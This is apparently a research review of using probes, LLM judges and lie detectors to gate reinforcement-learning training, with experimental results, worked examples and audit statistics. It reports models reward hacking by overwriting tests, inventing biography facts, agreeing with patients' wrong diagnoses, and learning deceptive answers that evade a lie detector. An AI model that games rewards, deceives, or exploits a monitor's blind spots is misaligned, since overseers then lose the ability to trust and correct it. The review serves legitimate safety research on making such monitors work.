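A penalty from a probe can also change the activations the probe reads. Wong and colleagues measure this as *representation drift*, which is the probe's score for a text on the trained model's activations minus its score for the same text on the untrained model's. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a drift of −0.3 means the text looks much less suspicious to the probe after training.

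| How they used the probe | Average drift | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| General deception probe, penalty | −0.24 | took over in most runs |
| General deception probe, screening | none | took over in some runs |
| Probe trained on cheats from this task, penalty, same seeds | 0.00 | suppressed |
| Probe trained on cheats from this task, penalty, new seeds | −0.32 | suppressed |
| Collapsed runs with a probe | −0.62 | replaced by useless answers |

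Screening prevented the drift but not all the cheating, because some cheats had scored below the threshold from the start. For judges, screening had no benefit.

Drift was only weakly related to dominance, with a correlation of −0.24, so keeping the monitor's influence low is not a reliable way to avoid it. Drift can also happen when nothing looks wrong. In one run with a low threshold, the probe at first flagged about 60% of the attempts, all of them false alarms. The penalty prevented cheating completely, and by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. But its recall on stored cheats had fallen from 89% to 48%, so it would have missed about half of the cheating if the model had started to cheat later.

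These results help explain why the two studies disagree about probe penalties. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of cheating on this task, while the main probe of the 2026 study was trained on general examples of deception and was much worse at detecting test overwriting. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheats from the task, penalties based on it also suppressed cheating. The successful 2025 runs may also have had drift, which that study did not measure.

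The better method therefore depends on the monitor. If the developer has many examples of the cheat, a penalty from a probe trained on them can work well, provided someone checks for drift. But a developer with that many examples can often fix the flaw in the scoring instead. If the probe was trained on other data, dropping the attempts it flags at a low threshold seems safer. Neither method helps if the monitor misses the behaviour altogether.

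### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues tested these lessons on two other tasks, again with ten seeds. In the first, the model answers patients' questions, half of which suggest a wrong diagnosis. It earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's mistake. In the second, it writes short biographies. The reward counts detail twice as much as accuracy, so the model can score well by inventing facts.

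The improved set-ups used a lower threshold and easier training problems. The judge was also a more capable model, and the probe screened attempts instead of penalising them. The changes in the rate of cheating, relative to no monitor, were:

| Task and monitor | Ordinary penalty | Improved set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | no reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
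| Biographies, probe | no reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | no reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, both improved monitors brought cheating down to the level of a model trained without the flaw in the reward. The probe did this despite being a poor detector, with an AUC of 0.65. Lowering its threshold raised recall on stored answers from 18% to 75%, but also raised the false positive rate from 10% to 48%. Performance fell by only 1.2 points even though the probe screened out about half of the honest answers. The easier questions probably helped. The untrained model answered 56% of them correctly, so the half of a group that remained would usually still contain both right and wrong answers.

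The biography probe shows the limits of this approach. It had a recall of 68% on stored answers but caught only about 30% of the invented biographies that appeared during training. Its false positive rate on stored answers was 32%. If that rate also held during training, the probe flagged honest and dishonest biographies about equally often, and screening with it was little different from dropping attempts at random. When the researchers undid their changes one at a time, screening and the easier problems each turned out to have made the result slightly worse.

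The improved judge stopped models from inventing facts on a mass scale but didn't fully restore accuracy. Wikipedia supported 23% of claims before training, 11% after training without a monitor, and 32% after training with the judge. The figure was 49% for models trained on a reward that weighted detail and accuracy equally. In both tasks, the researchers chose the thresholds using examples from the task itself, so a developer facing an unknown kind of cheating would probably do worse.

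### Scaling the reward by a concept score

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, try to avoid needing examples of the cheat. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, in which the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut in one sentence but not the other. Averaging the difference in the model's activations across the pairs gives a direction for the concept "shortcut". An attempt's score is the dot product of its activations with that direction.

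Their method, *Advantage Modification*, lowers the reward of attempts with above-average scores before GRPO calculates the advantages. If z is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's score exceeds the group's average, the better of their two versions multiplies its reward by

1 − α / (1 + e^(−z))

and leaves attempts with below-average scores unchanged. The other version subtracts α·z.

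With the recommended α of 2, the multiplier is zero just above the group's average and approaches −1 for high scores, which makes it a harsh graded penalty starting at the average rather than a soft gate. A cheating attempt scoring one standard deviation above the average would receive −1.6 instead of 3.5. With α = 1, it would receive 0.9, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. This fits the paper's results for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, which cheated in 84.0% of test attempts with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2.

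Multiplying does less harm than subtracting a fixed amount when the detector wrongly flags an honest failure. It lowers the reward by at most 1.0, while the standard penalty of Wong and colleagues lowers it by 3.0. A false alarm on a correct solution still removes the whole reward or more.

| | Phi-4-mini, cheating | Phi-4-mini, problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B, cheating | Llama-3.2-3B, problems solved |
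|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Subtracting | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplying | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

With Qwen3-4B, the model that Wong and colleagues used, multiplying reduced cheating from 79.0% to 18.1%. When Wu and Tang trained the first two models without access to the tests, the method had almost no effect on how many problems the models solved. This is surprising because the method takes away the reward of every attempt with an above-average score.

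The judge suppressed the cheating nearly as well, with a general prompt and no access to activations. Wu and Tang did not compare their method with screening or with a trained probe, and they chose α from results on one of the models in the table. They write that the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but all attempts at one problem would have the same activations there, so the actual calculation presumably uses tokens from the attempts themselves.

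The method leaves between 15% and 25% cheating, which is too much for it to be used alone. The "shortcut" direction stayed almost the same in models trained without the intervention. Wu and Tang don't report whether it also stayed the same in models trained against the score, where Wong and colleagues found drift.

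## How does training change the scores that the detector gives?

A pretraining filter can't change the documents it scores, so if it misses 36% of the malware in a fixed dataset, its miss rate stays the same throughout the run. In on-policy training, where the model learns from its own attempts, each update changes the next batch. Attempts that pass the gate become more common, including those that passed only because the detector missed them. The gate can therefore get worse even if the detector and the tasks stay the same.

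### Selection for what the detector misses

Suppose harmful attempts come in two kinds, and both earn full reward when the monitor misses them. Kind A makes up 95% of these attempts, and the monitor catches 90% of them. Kind B makes up the other 5%, and the monitor catches only 10% of them. The overall TPR is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86%.

The developer screens out flagged attempts, so only the missed ones reinforce the harm. Let each kind grow at every step by a factor of

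e^(0.1 · miss rate)

Kind A then grows by about 1% per step and kind B by about 9%. After 50 steps, kind A has grown by a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65, and kind B by a factor of e^4.5, or 90. Kind B's share of the harm is now

0.05 × 90 / (0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 1.65) = 74%

and the overall TPR is 0.26 × 90% + 0.74 × 10%, or about 31%. The last column of the table assumes that 2% of attempts are harmful at the start and that benign attempts have no growth of their own.

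| Step | Kind B's share of the harm | Overall TPR | Harmful share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 86% | 2% |
| 25 | 28% | 68% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 74% | 31% | 11% |
| 75 | 96% | 14% | 48% |

The monitor would give any particular attempt the same score at step 75 as at step 0. Only the mix of attempts has changed.

For any number of kinds, each step lowers the TPR by about 0.1 times the variance of the miss rate across harmful attempts. At the start, this variance is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.8², or 0.03, so the TPR falls by only 0.3 points per step. It falls fastest, by 1.6 points per step, around step 37, when the two kinds are equally common. A developer who checked the monitor after ten steps would find a TPR of 82% and might reasonably conclude that the monitor was still effective.

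If the errors don't depend on the kind, the variance is zero and the TPR doesn't fall. A monitor that misses a random 14% of each kind lets both double in 50 steps, but kind B stays at 5% of the harm and the TPR stays at 86%. This may partly explain why monitors with random errors did comparatively well in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

The result depends on the growth rule. Rad and colleagues derive this multiplicative growth for updates that increase reward while keeping each new version of the model close to the last. Their equation for plain GRPO has an extra factor, which makes a behaviour's growth also depend on how common it already is. Initial growth then depends on the number of missed attempts of each kind. Out of 1,000 harmful attempts, the monitor misses 95 of kind A and 45 of kind B, so kind A would grow faster and the TPR would rise slightly. Kind B would grow faster only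 if it started as more than 10% of harmful attempts. Neither rule is exact for a real model, in which different behaviours share parameters, but a rare blind spot is probably less dangerous than the table suggests.

### Planting errors in a checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how different kinds of checker error affect training. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct checker, the share of right answers rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then added errors to the checker. Accepting a wrong answer is like a monitor missing a harmful attempt, and rejecting a right answer is like a false alarm.

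Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Errors tied to a feature of the answer could have a much larger effect. In one version, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one. By about step 50, the model had learned to get close enough that the checker accepted nearly 100% of its wrong answers. Almost every attempt then earned full reward, so the model had nothing to learn from and its accuracy stalled.

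In another version, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start with it and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. When the word was "python", the model wrote code, invented the code's output and got nearly everything wrong. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

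To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate what they call the *conditional advantage* of a feature. This is the average advantage that attempts with the feature would have if the checker were correct. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases:

| | Attempts with the phrase are better than average | Attempts with the phrase are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase common at the start | accuracy stalls | accuracy collapses |
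| Phrase rare at the start | phrase can still spread, and accuracy stalls | phrase dies out |

The initial frequency therefore matters, as in the GRPO equation of Rad and colleagues. The initial error rate alone is a poor predictor of how good the trained model will be. When the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, leaving only errors in one direction, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start. But the trained models were worse, probably because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

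Training can also reduce false alarms. One checker rejected every answer in English, including, at first, nearly all the correct ones. Of the two models trained with it, the smaller learned to answer in Chinese, and the larger inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than usual. If a monitor wrongly flags a certain phrase, the model may stop using the phrase and keep the ability.

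A correct checker at every tenth step was enough to prevent the stalling, but preventing the collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the faulty checker usually still accepted nearly everything, because the model learned to combine the rewarded feature with correct reasoning. A few accurate checks may therefore protect performance without repairing the detector's TPR.

### When TPR minus FPR decides the outcome

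For random errors, there is a much simpler rule. In the theory from the previous section, wrong answers become rarer as long as J, the TPR minus the FPR, is above zero. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model on programming problems and flipping the verdicts at random:

| J | Problems solved after training |
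|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 20.8% |

The untrained model solved about 12.8%. A checker slightly worse than chance can therefore destroy almost all of the model's ability.

Other experiments also found that training can tolerate many random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a best test reward of 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, and each is taken from the best point in its run, which makes noisy training look better than it is. The tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which one model scored 75.9% on a mathematics test after training with correct rewards and 72.0% after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions. Another model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

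*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that random errors lead to a strictly worse model, which seems to contradict Rad and colleagues' result that they only slow learning. Gupta and Joshi trace the difference partly to the *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. In the theory, the share of wrong answers eventually falls to zero if J is positive and there is no KL penalty. When the penalty is included, the model settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. Noise weakens the effect of the reward, so more wrong answers remain however long training lasts.

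*Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the error rates and corrects the updates for them. This should work as long as the rates stay constant, but in the example with two kinds of harm, an estimate from the first step would be badly wrong by step 50. The theory also assumes that errors are independent, but according to Gupta and Joshi, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same problem. Some of that correlation may arise only because certain problems are hard.

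The bigger problem with J is that it averages over kinds of harm. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of kind A but only 2% of kind B, and has an FPR of 5%. Its overall J is 0.81, which looks excellent, but 98% of kind B passes, compared with 95% of benign attempts. If passing the monitor earns the reward, kind B is rewarded more often than any other behaviour. Under the multiplicative rule, kind B would take about 2,300 steps to grow from 0.1% of attempts to half of them, so a short run might never reveal the problem. Rad and colleagues note that the TPR and FPR may drift during training, in which case J gives only the current direction.

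### Errors that nobody planted

Models also learn to exploit the errors of real checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that generic opening phrases could fool. When a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted. In a third, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

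*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models to explain which features had determined a decision. It had an exact checker for these explanations, so it could train on a degraded version and still score every attempt correctly. A typical hacked explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, since a long enough list is bound to include the right ones. The paper concludes that when a checker scores some behaviour too highly, training exploits the error only if the model can produce that behaviour. Training on the exact checker raised the score from 0.73 to 0.87 in 150 steps, so the task was learnable.

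But a checker can make many mistakes without any such effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the ordinary unit tests of a programming benchmark. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests accepted 15.3% of the untrained model's programs that a fuller set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps. These errors inflated the reward during training but did not change accuracy on new problems, probably because each weak test accepts particular wrong programs for its own problem, so no single trick works across all problems.

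These results suggest that a developer should ask whether the model could learn to produce the attempts that the detector misses. A detector that misses a few odd cases may be safer than one with a higher TPR that passes any attempt that begins with a certain phrase.

### Training against a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on how models adapt to a detector. The detector changes the labels that mark which of two answers is better, rather than gating updates, and the model learns from those labels.

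Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. They count an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background information.

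The detector is a probe on the middle layer of a Llama model with eight billion parameters. It was trained on 5% of the examples, then used to help label the rest. The simulated labellers like deceptive answers, but if the detector flags one, a more careful labeller reviews it and recognises the lie. An undetected lie is worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, and these values set the probability that the labeller prefers one answer to the other. The labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. For a detected lie, the paper's formula gives about 12%, although its text gives 5%.

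Next, they trained models on these labels in two ways. With GRPO, a reward model first learns to predict the labels, and the language model then generates eight answers per question and learns from their predicted rewards. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model learns only from the answers already in the dataset. Comparing the two methods comes close to directly comparing on-policy training with training on a fixed dataset.

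With GRPO, over 85% of the models' answers were deceptive when the detector's true positive rate (TPR) was below about 75%. Elsewhere the paper gives this threshold as 70% or 60%. When the TPR was above 90%, the models were mostly honest. With DPO, the share of deceptive answers rose gradually as the TPR fell, but stayed below 25% at realistic TPRs.

The rewards alone don't explain where GRPO switches. If a model lied without regard to the detector, its average reward at a TPR of t would be

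−1 · t + 2 · (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

A lie's average reward is higher than the truth's only if t is below one third. At a TPR of 70%, an ordinary lie gets −0.1 on average and the truth gets 1, so lying should not have raised the reward. It did because the GRPO models learned to write the kind of lie that the detector misses. The DPO models seem not to have learned this. By Cundy and Gleave's figures, the labellers preferred lies 17% of the time at a TPR of 82%, and the DPO model trained at that TPR lied 15% of the time.

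The detector read the activations of the original model throughout, not those of the model in training. The drift in activations that Wong and colleagues found therefore can't explain these results, so the answers themselves must have changed.

When the TPR was about 70%, the share of lies fell towards zero with a strong KL penalty, but about 90% of the answers were undetected lies with a weak one. With the weakest penalty, the answers all followed one template, starting with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". The penalty mattered much less at a TPR of about 90% and made no significant difference to DPO. The penalty probably helps because the evasive wording is far from anything the reference model would write, but this only works if the reference model is itself honest.

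Cundy and Gleave also compared the scores of three trained models, using 100 questions for each:

| Training method | TPR during labelling | Deceptive answers | Detector scores of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | much like those of honest answers |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% | nearly all below the threshold, but many well above honest answers |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | clearly raised, although most answers were honest |

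In the second case, the detector still had useful information. A lower threshold would have caught many of the lies, but also raised more false alarms. This makes sense, because the labels depended only on whether a score was above the threshold, so the model gained nothing by lowering a score that was already below it. A penalty proportional to the score would keep rewarding lower scores and might remove this signal. In the third case, a lower threshold would have flagged mostly honest answers.

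When Cundy and Gleave made the reward model more accurate by training it on the exact rewards, training needed a detector with a higher TPR to produce an honest model, presumably because the reward model could better distinguish lies that the detector catches from lies that it misses. They suggest that larger models might learn this difference from fewer examples. But lie detectors also improve with scale. Their detector's AUC rose from 0.981 on a model with one billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. In training runs on models of one to eight billion parameters, they found no clear effect of size.

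They also tried accepting the detector's labels without review, which meant that honest answers could also receive the low reward. This saves much labelling and is closer to how an automatic gate works. The preliminary results were similar at TPRs between 50% and 90%, but above 90% deception seemed to increase again. A TPR that high requires a low threshold, which causes more false alarms, and these may show the reward model what the detector responds to.

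The exact switching point probably won't carry over to other settings. The study used one dataset, with one lie for every truthful answer, and simulated labellers who usually prefer a lie to the truth when the detector misses it. Still, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al.) also found that training against a deception detector can produce either honest or evasive models, depending on the training setup.

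### Retraining the detector

Labelling some of the model's new attempts and retraining the detector on them can help, but the benefit may not last. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained a judge on phrases known to fool it. The average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs, and retraining prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But a new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, warns that a single correction stops working after the next round of training, because the model moves towards whatever the checker still gets wrong.

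Research on *performative prediction* studies this kind of loop in general. A bank's credit scores, for example, can affect who gets a loan and on what terms, and so who repays. If θ stands for the predictor's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, a predictor is *performatively stable* when

θ minimises the average loss on data from D(θ)

A predictor is stable if retraining it on the data it has produced would not change it. Repeated retraining converges to a stable predictor if the loss function is well-behaved and the data respond only weakly to the predictor. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that without these conditions, a single stable predictor may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find. The paper proves more generally that algorithms with low *regret* reach a form of stability no matter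 how the data respond. Regret is how much worse a series of predictors does than the best fixed one would have done on the same data.

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, covers extensions including generative models trained on their own data, which is closer to on-policy training. A gate is stable when retraining no longer changes it, but a stable gate can still let most of the harm through.

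In the running example, suppose the model adapts to any threshold so that the mean score of harmful attempts falls 0.5 below it, or stays at its original value of 2 if that is lower. Benign scores and the base rate of 2% stay the same, and a leak counts as much as 13.5 lost benign attempts. The developer starts with a threshold of 1.645, waits for the model to adapt, calculates the best threshold for the new data, and repeats. After a few rounds, the threshold settles at about 1.68. The gate now catches only 31% of the harm and loses about 45,000 benign attempts in every million attempts.

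A developer who knew how the model would respond could set the threshold at 2.5. The harmful attempts would keep their original mean of 2, and the gate would again catch 31% of them, but it would lose only about 6,000 benign attempts. The developer who retrains never finds this threshold, because a lower one looks better on any fixed batch of data.

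## How can one tell whether a gate still works?

The easiest number to watch is the share of examples that the gate flags, but it can't reveal the leak. With π as the base rate, that share equals

π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

so one observed number depends on three unknown ones. As the earlier example of falling harmful scores showed, the leak can double while the share barely moves.

Social media companies have the same problem when they report how many posts they remove. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that a rise in removed hate speech could mean more hate speech, more moderation or a new policy. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on about 1.7 million comments, 5.9% of them toxic. It was nearly 95% accurate, and 58% of its removals were correct, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments.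 Measuring that share requires labels for comments the filter kept. A developer likewise needs a better judge to label a random sample of the examples that passed the gate.

A gate that flags nothing may also be disconnected from its detector. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a coffee brand's ordering assistant. Its automated gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate never read the judge's scores. A developer can find such faults by sending a few known harmful examples through the whole pipeline and checking what weight each one gets.

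### How many labels an audit needs

In the running example, 0.77% of the examples that pass the gate are harmful. If the developer labels n of them at random and finds a share p harmful, the 95% interval is about

p ± 1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

Measuring this leak to within 0.2 percentage points therefore takes 1.96² · 0.0077 · 0.9923 / 0.002², or about 7,300 labels. Even then, the true number of leaked examples could be between about 5,350 and 9,100. With another 1,000 labels from the flagged examples, the developer could estimate the FPR as 5% give or take 0.2 points, but the TPR only as 64% give or take 7 points.

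If the sample contains no harmful examples, the developer can still calculate an upper bound on the harmful share of the kept examples. When the true share is q, the chance of finding none in n labels is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. Finding none in 3,000 labels therefore supports only an upper bound of about 0.1%, which in the running example allows more than 900 harmful examples among those kept.

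Much smaller samples are enough to detect a large change. Suppose the developer labels 300 kept examples at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and raises an alarm if at least 7 are harmful. If the leak stays at 0.77%, this check gives a false alarm about 1% of the time. If the leak rises to 5%, the check misses the rise less than 1% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the 300 examples should be attempts at different problems, because attempts at the same problem tend to be similar.

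### Sampling by score

*Stratified sampling* needs fewer labels because it uses what the detector already knows. The developer divides the kept examples into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band, and scales each result up to the size of its band. If band h contains N_h examples and the developer labels n_h of them, then

estimated leak = sum over bands of N_h · (harmful examples found in h / n_h)

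The best number of labels for a band is proportional to N_h · √(p_h · (1 − p_h)), where p_h is the harmful share in that band. In the running example, with three bands:

| Score | Examples kept | Harmful share | Labels | Examples each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 490,455 | 0.09% | 1,070 | 458 |
| 0 to 1 | 337,235 | 0.8% | 2,170 | 155 |
| 1 to 1.645 | 110,536 | 3.7% | 1,490 | 74 |

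These 4,730 labels measure the leak as precisely as 7,300 random labels would. The developer can also use the weights to estimate the detector's error rates by treating the flagged examples as a fourth band. The TPR is the total weight of examples labeled harmful above the threshold divided by the total weight of all examples labeled harmful, and the FPR is the same ratio for examples labeled benign.

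The harmful share of each band is unknown at the start, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample in each band and using it to allocate the remaining labels. On six Reddit forums, they estimated that stratifying would save 15% to 42% of the labels. A poor detector makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias it, because the labels come from people. The gain can be larger if the classifier is good. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. Labelling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

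The method is weakest when harmful examples score very low. Suppose a new kind of malware adds 2,000 examples with scores below 0. With 1,070 labels in the lowest band, the developer would find about five harmful examples, enough to notice. With only 60, the developer would find none about 74% of the time, and finding just one would add about 8,200 to the estimated leak. *Agile Modeling* (2023), on building image classifiers quickly, left out the weights because they would be extremely large for the lowest band. Leaving them out makes the results steadier, but the results no longer estimate the error rates on the real data.

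*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily audit at the image-sharing company Pinterest. The audit samples high-scoring content more often but gives every item some chance of selection, then corrects for the unequal chances. In a simulation, making the scores much less informative widened the interval around the estimate by 63% but left the estimate almost unbiased. Raising each score to the fourth power before sampling relied on the scores too heavily and made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores.

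### When the better judge makes mistakes

The judge's false alarms also matter more when harm is rare. If a judge catches 95% of harmful examples and wrongly marks 1% of benign ones, the measured leak among the kept examples would be 1.7% instead of the true 0.77%. The formula that recovers a base rate from the share flagged can correct this, using the judge's error rates instead of the detector's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this formula and adds a confidence interval that also accounts for uncertainty in those rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge's TPR is only slightly above its FPR.

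Even with a good judge, an error of 0.2 percentage points in its assumed false positive rate shifts the estimated leak by about 0.2 points. Measuring a false positive rate of 1% that precisely would take about 9,500 benign examples with reliable labels. It takes less work to have people check everything the judge marks as harmful, about 126 of 7,300 examples here, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many harmful examples the judge misses.

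### How precisely a developer can set a threshold

If the audit shows that the threshold should move, the new threshold will have its own sampling error. The obvious way to get an FPR of 5% is to choose the score that 5% of a labelled benign sample exceed. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this method in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using the same two score distributions as the running example. The true FPR was above 5% in about half of their 1,000 datasets.

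They propose a slightly higher threshold. Let α be the highest acceptable FPR, and set the threshold at the k-th lowest of n benign scores. The true FPR exceeds α only if at least k of the n scores fall below the score that a share α of all benign examples exceed. The probability of this is

P(at least k successes in n trials, each with success probability 1 − α)

The developer takes the smallest k that brings this probability down to 5%. With 1,000 benign examples and α = 5%, 38 rather than 50 of them may exceed the threshold. In the running example, that typically raises the threshold to about 1.77 and lowers the TPR from 64% to 59%.

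With the smallest sample that can give this guarantee, the threshold is the highest benign score, and the number of benign examples n must satisfy (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 5%, where α is the target FPR. That takes 59 examples for an FPR of 5% and 299 for 1%. But a threshold set from only 59 examples would typically be about 2.27, where the gate catches only 39% of the harm.

Cundy and Gleave ran into this limit in their lie-detector study, where they set thresholds on about 300 validation examples. The detector already had a TPR of 50% to 60% at a threshold that produced no false alarms on these examples, so they could not choose stricter thresholds. On the full dataset, a TPR of 50% corresponded to an FPR of about 0.1%. At that rate, even 300 benign examples would produce only 0.3 false alarms on average. They estimate that setting thresholds more finely would take thousands of examples. Under Tong and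 colleagues' formula, limiting the FPR to 0.1% with 95% confidence takes at least 2,995 benign examples.

Like any threshold set on stored examples, this one has to be reset when the benign data change.

### Keeping one detector out of training

A second detector can check far more examples than people can, but it is most useful if training never rewards the model for passing it. An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains why, using the example of a test applied to whole models. In the example, 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass.

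By the post's estimate, about 10% of passing models are aligned if the developer trains the model to pass, because training mostly teaches misaligned models to pass. If the developer instead tests only finished models and discards those that fail, half of the passing models are aligned. Only 18% of models pass, so getting one that passes takes between five and six training runs on average.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that holding the test back isn't always better. What matters is

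odds of alignment after passing = (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned) · odds before the test

Training on the test can improve the outcome even if it makes the test useless. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the result would be better than the 50% reached by discarding models that fail. The reply also argues that developers can't afford to discard many expensive runs, and that the runs are unlikely to be independent. If one fails, the next probably has a lower chance of success than the developer first thought.

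For a gate, this suggests using one detector during training and reserving another for deciding when to intervene. The gate can still improve what the model learns, and the reserved detector remains a fairer check. Cundy and Gleave also recommend held-out monitoring. But a developer who keeps adjusting the run until it passes the held-out detector is gradually training against that detector too.

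Wong and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether failures carry over to detectors outside training. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three other language models not used in training fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. The intervals are wide (the last runs from 12% to 48%), but most of the failure seems to have carried over.

A possible reason is that the cheats that fooled the judge more often contained explanations and reassuring printouts, such as a message that all tests had passed. In the monitored runs, 29% of cheats had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. The same explanations may well fool other language models. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might reduce the effect.

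A held-out language model is therefore a weak check on another language model. A different kind of evidence, such as hidden tests that run the code, should be better. *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking while a model writes code, uses hidden tests and a judge only to label examples and never gives their results to the monitor.

### Choosing a response

The right response to a failing gate depends on what the labelled examples show:

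| Response | Useful when | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | the base rate or the benign scores have changed | does little about harm that scores like benign text |
| Recalibrate | a soft gate or a review band uses the stated probabilities | does not improve the ranking |
| Retrain the detector | the detector misses a recognisable new kind of harm | needs labelled examples of that harm |
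| Add a detector | the new detector catches what the old one misses | the two may make the same mistakes |
| Stop the run | the leak is growing faster than the developer can repair the gate | loses time and computation |

Moving the threshold is the easiest response, but it can't make the detector recognize a type of harmful text it misses. If the 2,000 new malware examples had the same scores as benign text, lowering the threshold from 1.645 to 1.00 would catch only about 220 more of them. It would also catch about 4,050 more of the ordinary harmful examples and wrongly flag another 106,500 benign ones.

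Retraining the detector requires examples of what it misses, and a random audit finds few of them. The 7,300 labeled examples above would include only about 56 harmful ones. After retraining, the next audit needs a fresh sample, because the new detector was trained on examples from the old one.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives some evidence that retraining a probe can work when a model's activations change. The model evaded a fixed probe by shifting its activations across the probe's boundary. Probes that the researchers kept training, or refitted from scratch after each update to the model, could still find the harmful signal. Whether the researchers retrained the probe mattered more than how they did it. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways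 that lead to a new, hidden form of cheating.

The benefit of adding a second detector depends on how similar its errors are to the first detector's. Suppose the developer adds a second detector as good as the first, sums the two scores and keeps the FPR at 5%. The leak falls from 7,226 to about 2,370 if the scores are independent within each class, but only to about 6,430 if their correlation within each class is 0.8.

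Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Adding a probe or a program that runs tests therefore seems more promising than adding another language model.

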